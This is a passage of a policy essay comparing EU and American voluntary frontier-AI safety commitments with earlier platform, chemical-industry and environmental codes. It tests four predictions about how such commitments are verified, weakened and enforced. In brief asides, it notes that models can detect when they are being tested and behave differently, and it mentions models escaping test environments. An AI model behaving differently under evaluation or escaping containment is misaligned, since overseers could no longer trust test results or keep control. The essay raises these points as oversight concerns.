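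Test results are easier to verify. The implementing regulation allows the Commission enough access to rerun a company's tests and compare the scores. But the AI Office lacks enough skilled staff to do this routinely, and it has not shown publicly that it has done it at all.

Repeating a test would not settle every dispute, however, because companies also decide how to interpret the results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI handled refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could have completed, so OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. OpenAI's method gives it a capability score of 50%, but another company with the same results could count refusals as failures and report 30%. The AI Office could confirm that both calculations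 are correct and still be unable to compare the two models.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies have to make such choices. Each company would have to state what it chose and why, which would make companies easier to compare without setting a single standard for safety. The list would partly fill the gap left by the performance indicators dropped from the GPAI Code, and would cost the AI Office much less than repeating every test. But the companies would still supply the explanations, so the list could complement verification but not replace it.

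Hungary proposed in an informal discussion paper in October 2026 that the EU go further and put a Frontier AI Safety Team of its own experts inside the laboratories. The team would take part in development and testing, assess risks, and have the power to slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, raised the proposal again on 1 December at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also recently called for independent outside experts in development and testing. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives. One of Martino Lena's examples supports him. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before its release.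 A few days later, Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators on its premises, a decision it could reverse just as quickly.

Evaluators inside a laboratory would see problems that a report submitted on release day might leave out, and they could act before a model was able to escape. Hungary's proposal would probably need new legislation, because the AI Act excludes much of the research and testing that the evaluators would oversee. Most leading laboratories are also in the United States, where the EU can't enforce a right of entry and would have to rely on threatening to close its market. Even with access, the EU would need to recruit scarce experts whom the AI Office is already struggling to hire.

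## What carries over from platforms to frontier AI, and what does not

The table compares the platform codes with the AI pledges and the GPAI Code on the five parts of a code, the consequences of leaving, and changes over time.

| | Hate speech code | Disinformation code | White House and Seoul pledges | GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The Commission and the platforms | Signatories, with Commission guidance from 2021 | Governments and companies | 13 independent experts, for the AI Office |
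| Who signs | Four companies in 2016, 12 by 2025 | 34 signatories in 2022, each choosing its own measures | 16 companies (White House), 20 by March 2025 (Seoul) | 21 companies in full; xAI one chapter |
| What is measured | Speed of review, removals | Mostly company actions | Mostly published documents | Companies' own tests and risk estimates |
| Who measures | Outside organisations that send notices | Companies, then auditors | Academics and campaign groups | Companies and their evaluators; the AI Office can also test |
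| What happens after a failure | A poor published score; audits since 2025 | Little until 2025; audits since | Criticism; some state laws since 2026 | Information requests; fines or withdrawal from the market if the company also broke the AI Act |
| Cost of leaving | Unknown, since even X stayed | No penalty for X's exit in 2023 | None for companies that rewrote their promises | The company must prove compliance another way |
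| What happened over time | Reviews within a day rose from 40% to 90%, then fell to 64% | Indicators multiplied in 2022; the largest platforms cut their measures by 31% in 2025 | Frameworks grew longer, promises to pause weaker | Drafters removed the performance indicators; formal requests began in August 2026 |

The platform record is useful for AI only if it leads to predictions that could be proved wrong, so each of the four predictions below has a threshold and a time limit. The exact numbers are judgements based roughly on the record of the platform codes.

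### Measured performance rises under attention and later slips

If a regulator or outside group repeatedly measures frontier companies by the same method, their average result will rise within two years, then lose at least a fifth of that gain within three years of its peak. Under the hate speech code, the share of notices reviewed within a day lost about half of its gain, and the removal rate lost about a fifth.

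Suitable measures for AI would be the share of Model Reports that reach the AI Office by release day, or the share of new models that outside evaluators test before release. The prediction fails if the measured share never rises, or if it stays near its peak for three years.

Nobody has yet repeated an AI measure for long enough to test this. Several companies published their safety frameworks in the week or so before the French summit, which gives some support for the rise. The evidence for a decline is weak. Most companies scored lower in the latest AI Safety Index than in the previous one, but the editions were only seven months apart and the panel had changed.

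Effects have also faded in other industries. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, reports that the American climate programme Climate Wise changed participants' behaviour for one to two years at most.

### Reports count activities more than outcomes

In the public summaries that companies publish under the GPAI Code through 2027, more than half of the figures will count things the company did, such as tests run or accounts blocked. Fewer than a quarter will estimate harm or how often safeguards failed. Two people could check this prediction by independently classifying every figure.

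The GPAI Code has no performance indicators, but AI companies publish how well their models perform at dangerous tasks, which platforms never had to do. All 16 White House signatories reported capabilities in some form, and a Model Report must include all relevant test results.

A capability score measures a hazard rather than an activity or an outcome, and it can embarrass the company that publishes it, which a count of deleted accounts seldom does. This is therefore the prediction most likely to fail for AI, at least in the reports that the AI Office receives. The public may see much less, since companies are required to publish a summary at most.

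### Companies narrow commitments when these become auditable

At least a quarter of the companies that make a set of commitments will drop or weaken some of them within a year before or after an outside body gains the power to check them. This will mainly affect commitments about the risk itself, and administrative ones much less. All four large platform companies did this in 2025, before the first audits of the disinformation code.

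The equivalent period for the GPAI Code runs from August 2025 to August 2027. Signatories cannot drop individual measures as the platforms did, but they could narrow their commitments by withdrawing from a chapter, raising the threshold at which they consider a risk unacceptable, or reducing their safety margins.

So far the evidence is mostly against this prediction. The largest developers that signed the GPAI Code were all still signatories after enforcement began. Four companies did weaken their promises to pause, but competition explains those changes better than fear of an audit.

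Only changes made after signing should count as evidence for the prediction. Companies may have narrowed their commitments earlier, during the drafting, because they knew that enforcement was coming. The indicators disappeared at that stage, and Meta and xAI decided how much to sign. But almost any code loses something during negotiations, so counting those changes would make the prediction too easy to defend.

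There is a plausible reason to expect more promises to be cut from the code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) distinguishes between signing a code and making promises within it that go beyond the law. It argues that if regulators enforce these extra promises like legal duties, companies lose their incentive to do more than the minimum. It suggests that the Commission could rule out enforcement action over the extra promises, or protect companies that try in good faith to fulfil them. Either step would probably leave more promises in the code but give outsiders less reason to rely on them.

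### Leaving costs little unless a separate legal duty remains

By the end of 2028, no company will pay a fine or lose access to a market solely because it refused, left or rewrote a voluntary commitment. Any penalty will be for breaking a duty that also applies to companies that signed nothing. X's €120 million fine, for example, was for three infringements of general duties under the DSA.

The evidence from AI so far is consistent with the platform record. Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code and has faced no known penalty, and the AI Office seems to have decided where to send its first formal requests based on companies' conduct. Outside the EU, Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline without formal consequences.

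Refusing to sign the GPAI Code costs a large company something, but probably not much. If a company has a 5% chance of a €600 million fine and signing would reduce that fine by a tenth, signing is worth €3 million in expected fines avoided, plus any savings on paperwork.

This prediction could most easily fail in the United States. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. No public evidence shows that it did so to punish Anthropic for refusing a voluntary arrangement. If the government did the same to a company for declining to join its "voluntary framework", the prediction would be wrong, though outsiders might never find out because the framework is secret.

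### Where the comparison breaks down

**Access for testers.** Anyone can report a hundred posts to a platform and see how it responds. Outsiders can also try to make a public chatbot help with a crime, but this tests the safeguards around the model. To find out what the model could do without those safeguards, testers need a version that only the company can provide. The company also decides how long they have it and may restrict what they publish.

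This makes the Seoul pledges harder to check than the platform codes were. The Commission can now demand access to models, including their weights, so the problem matters less for the GPAI Code, provided the Commission has staff who can use that access. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a good test result may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

**Rare harms.** The hate speech rounds produced thousands of cases a year, enough to calculate a rate. A severe AI disaster may be so rare that its absence tells a regulator very little. If each of $n$ companies independently has a yearly probability $p$ of causing one, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

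$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^{nt}$$

If $p$, each company's annual chance of an incident, is 1%, 20 companies have a 37% chance of going five years without one. If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. So five years without an incident would be unsurprising even if the companies were ten times as dangerous as the regulator hoped.

Regulators can count events that are more frequent than severe harm, such as models escaping a test environment or safeguards failing under attack. These counts are useful only if the events predict severe harm, which is still an assumption. Because severe harm is rare, a code could fail for years without anyone noticing, which makes the outlook for AI codes worse than the platform record suggests.

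The GPAI Code had binding duties behind it almost immediately, whereas the platforms spent years under codes backed mainly by the threat of legislation. This favours the GPAI Code, because companies can't sign it to prevent legislation and then reduce their efforts once legislation is certain. The American pledges lack this advantage, except where a state has turned them into law. The advantage is also limited because Article 55 of the AI Act is about as vague as Article 35 of the DSA.

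The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a regulator can follow each one more closely than it could under a code with dozens of signatories. A small group may also find it easier to cooperate, because one or two members may gain enough from the industry's good reputation to bear more than their share of the cost.

On balance, having few companies makes monitoring easier but voluntary restraint harder. A single refusal leaves a larger gap, and a company that loses ground by being careful knows exactly which rivals will benefit. Averages also become unreliable. If one of nine companies falls from 50% to zero on some measure, the average drops by almost six points even though the other eight have not changed.

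Frontier models change so quickly that a detailed measure can be obsolete before a task force agrees to change it. The second version of the disinformation code came almost four years after the first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026, and less than three months later the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra.

Rapid model releases are a reason to prefer general duties tied to the state of the art over long lists of specific measures. They also benefit the regulator, because each new model normally requires a new report, which gives the AI Office many more chances to compare what companies promised with what they did.

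### The chemical industry's code

There are only a few platform codes, but researchers have studied voluntary programmes in other industries for decades, some with much better data. Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, resembles the AI pledges in several ways. The industry's reputation had collapsed after a series of accidents, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year without outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

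King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Because a pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of alcohol, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

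Here $e_{cit}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released in year $t$. The weight $w_c$ is one divided by the spill size, in pounds, that triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

For each plant, they then estimated how much a plant of its size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and subtracted this from its actual emissions. They averaged the results for each company's plants, weighted by size, to see whether the company was cleaner or dirtier than its peers and whether it was catching up.

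Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other companies, and in the main models they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to be members.

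The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and the industry improved faster after the programme began, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. The industry-wide trend alone would have suggested that the programme worked. The AI pledges have no comparable record for non-signatories or for the years before signing, so a similar improvement among AI companies could easily be mistaken for an effect of the pledges.

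Some caution is necessary because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were, and because the models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement. The programme also covered more than emissions. King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to show how well a company performed, and regulators face the same difficulty with AI disasters.

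King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where Joseph Rees had judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and a government regulator could inspect and shut down plants. King and Lenox conclude that a code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company. The AI Office comes closer to being an informed outsider than anyone who checked the early platform codes. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete intensely.

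Outside measurement may also have improved Responsible Care itself. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written later for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

### What other voluntary programmes achieved

Results from voluntary programmes more widely are mostly discouraging, but they vary with programme design. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides analysed more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants that monitored themselves, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008).

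Comparing signatories with non-signatories is difficult because the companies that join a code differ from those that do not. Heavily polluting companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it was. In AI, a simple comparison would probably make the codes look better than they are, because the first companies to sign the White House commitments also scored highest.

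The early success of a voluntary programme can also turn out to be smaller than it first appeared. In the 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then 50%. Khanna and Damon, as described by Coglianese and Nash, attributed a 28% reduction to the programme in its first three years. Vidovic and Khanna later found that companies had made most of the reductions before the programme began. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when the analysis left out two substances that companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol. Evaluators could also give the AI pledges too much credit, because many of the promises describe things that the leading companies may already have been doing.

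Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes have small effects at best, and that the most effective ones operate under regulatory threats and pressure from local communities. They also describe a "participation paradox": programmes that offer the largest rewards attract the fewest members, because governments make them demanding to join. The GPAI Code has avoided this problem, partly because companies must comply with the law anyway and the code gives them a known way to do so.

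The best evidence on the role of regulators comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a study of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

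These results support a strong AI Office, but they make it less clear that a legal threat makes a code work. Regular inspection seems to help, whereas a promise made under explicit threat may be less sincere. By that standard, the hate speech code started badly if, as reported, the Commission obtained it under threat. The results also suggest that the AI Office should inspect companies whether or not they have signed, because a signatory is more likely to keep its word when its competitors are inspected too.

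A company's history should affect how much trust it receives. Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer toxic pollution incidents on average, and that regulators then inspected them less. They found clear evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with worse records. The AI Office's lenient first year for signatories rewarded companies for signing, but this research suggests that a signature is a poor guide to a company's behavior unless the company already had a good record.

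More recent reviews reach similar conclusions about programme design. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants' environmental performance depended on how rigorously their programme governed them. The average result across all programmes is therefore a poor guide to how a well-run one performs.

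Food policy provides evidence from outside environmental regulation. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries. Most of the partnerships aimed to change recipes, for instance by reducing salt. The evidence that the partnerships worked was mixed. Their own documents showed weak implementation, monitoring and reporting, much as the early reports under the disinformation codes did.

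These studies make the prediction about signatories leaving more credible, because they repeatedly find that voluntary promises depend on something outside the code. They also suggest that the GPAI Code should do better than the Seoul commitments. They don't show how much better, since none of them deals with a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI or with harms as rare as those it might cause.

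### Data-protection codes as a precedent

Kutterer and Karathanasis suggest that the closest precedent may instead be the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Like codes under the AI Act, these give a company a formal way to show that it complies with the law, under a regulator's supervision. Both laws also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. When they wrote in March 2025, the Commission had never done this for a data protection code.

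They compare this power with German labour law, under which the state can extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could have made the GPAI Code binding on Meta as well. They thought this would stop companies that refused to sign from gaining an advantage over those that accepted stricter standards. The EU has since removed the power from the AI Act, so the GPAI Code no longer shares this feature with data-protection codes.

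Enforcement differed from the beginning, since national authorities enforce the GDPR, whereas the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Kutterer and Karathanasis expected signatories to be presumed to comply with the law, but the final safety chapter says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The GPAI Code is still closer in legal form to the GDPR codes than to the early platform codes, which were not tied to specific legal duties for the companies that signed. But the GDPR codes are much less useful for predicting what companies will do, because only two transnational codes had been approved after almost five years, leaving very little behaviour to learn from. The platform codes provide a decade of evidence, and two of the companies involved, Google and Microsoft, have also signed the GPAI Code.

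The data-protection codes suggest a further risk, because strict monitoring requirements discouraged organisations from producing codes at all. The GPAI Code attracted most of the leading Western developers, but only after its drafters had removed indicators that would have made developers easier to compare. If the AI Office wants to add common measures, it may have to accept that some companies will leave.

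### Do codes lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of codes can argue that governments often cannot legislate early on because they lack the votes or do not know what to require. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* notes that most voluntary environmental programmes deal with pollutants that no law yet covers, and for which legislative authority may be hard to obtain. Bryden and colleagues (2013), who reviewed agreements between governments and business, add that governments may use experience with such agreements to develop later legislation.

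The strongest example among the platform codes is advertising transparency, where the voluntary period gave officials a working model of an archive and a detailed list of its faults. Regulators who checked the platforms' 2018 promises found incomplete archives and missing data. The DSA then made it a legal duty to keep advertising archives and give researchers access to data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching both duties.

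AI has moved from voluntary commitments to legal duties faster than platforms did. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and by January 2026 California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators would have found that duty much harder to write if no company had produced a framework first.

Public support for legislation can also rise after companies announce a voluntary change, as Dana and Nadler (2019) found in two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs. They set out to test one possible explanation, that the announcement alerts people to a problem that needs regulation.

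Voluntary codes may instead delay law by weakening demand for it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made US voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which is easier to arrange in an industry as small as frontier AI.

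Erzse and colleagues studied the food industry's voluntary actions in low- and middle-income countries. They concluded that these actions failed to reduce exposure to unhealthy food and strategically pre-empted evidence-based regulation, according to Ingredients Network's *Voluntary actions by industry 'ineffective' for public health, warns 'realist review'*.

The codes may also have delayed legislation in Europe. In January 2018, while the hate speech figures were improving, the EU's justice commissioner said further legislation was unlikely, and the Commission did not propose the DSA until almost three years later. Even in the advertising example, seven years passed between the promise and the fine. But nobody knows whether the EU would have legislated sooner without the codes, and a law written in 2016 might have been poor.

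The experiments do not settle the dispute, because their results conflict and they measure opinions rather than whether laws are passed. The circumstances of each code are a better guide. A code is more likely to lead to law when legislators have already committed to acting and someone records failures those legislators can use. It is more likely to cause delay when nearly every leading company has signed and no law is on the way.

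At the federal level, the 2023 American pledges fit the second description. The companies promised to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues, and Congress has still not passed such a law. The pledges are unlikely to be the main reason, given the current administration's opposition to state AI rules, but legislators who preferred to wait could cite the pledges to justify the delay.

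In the EU the law already exists, so any delay would affect what it requires in practice. The Commission has accepted the GPAI Code but has not yet requested the European standard meant to replace it, so there is no deadline for replacing the code with anything more demanding.
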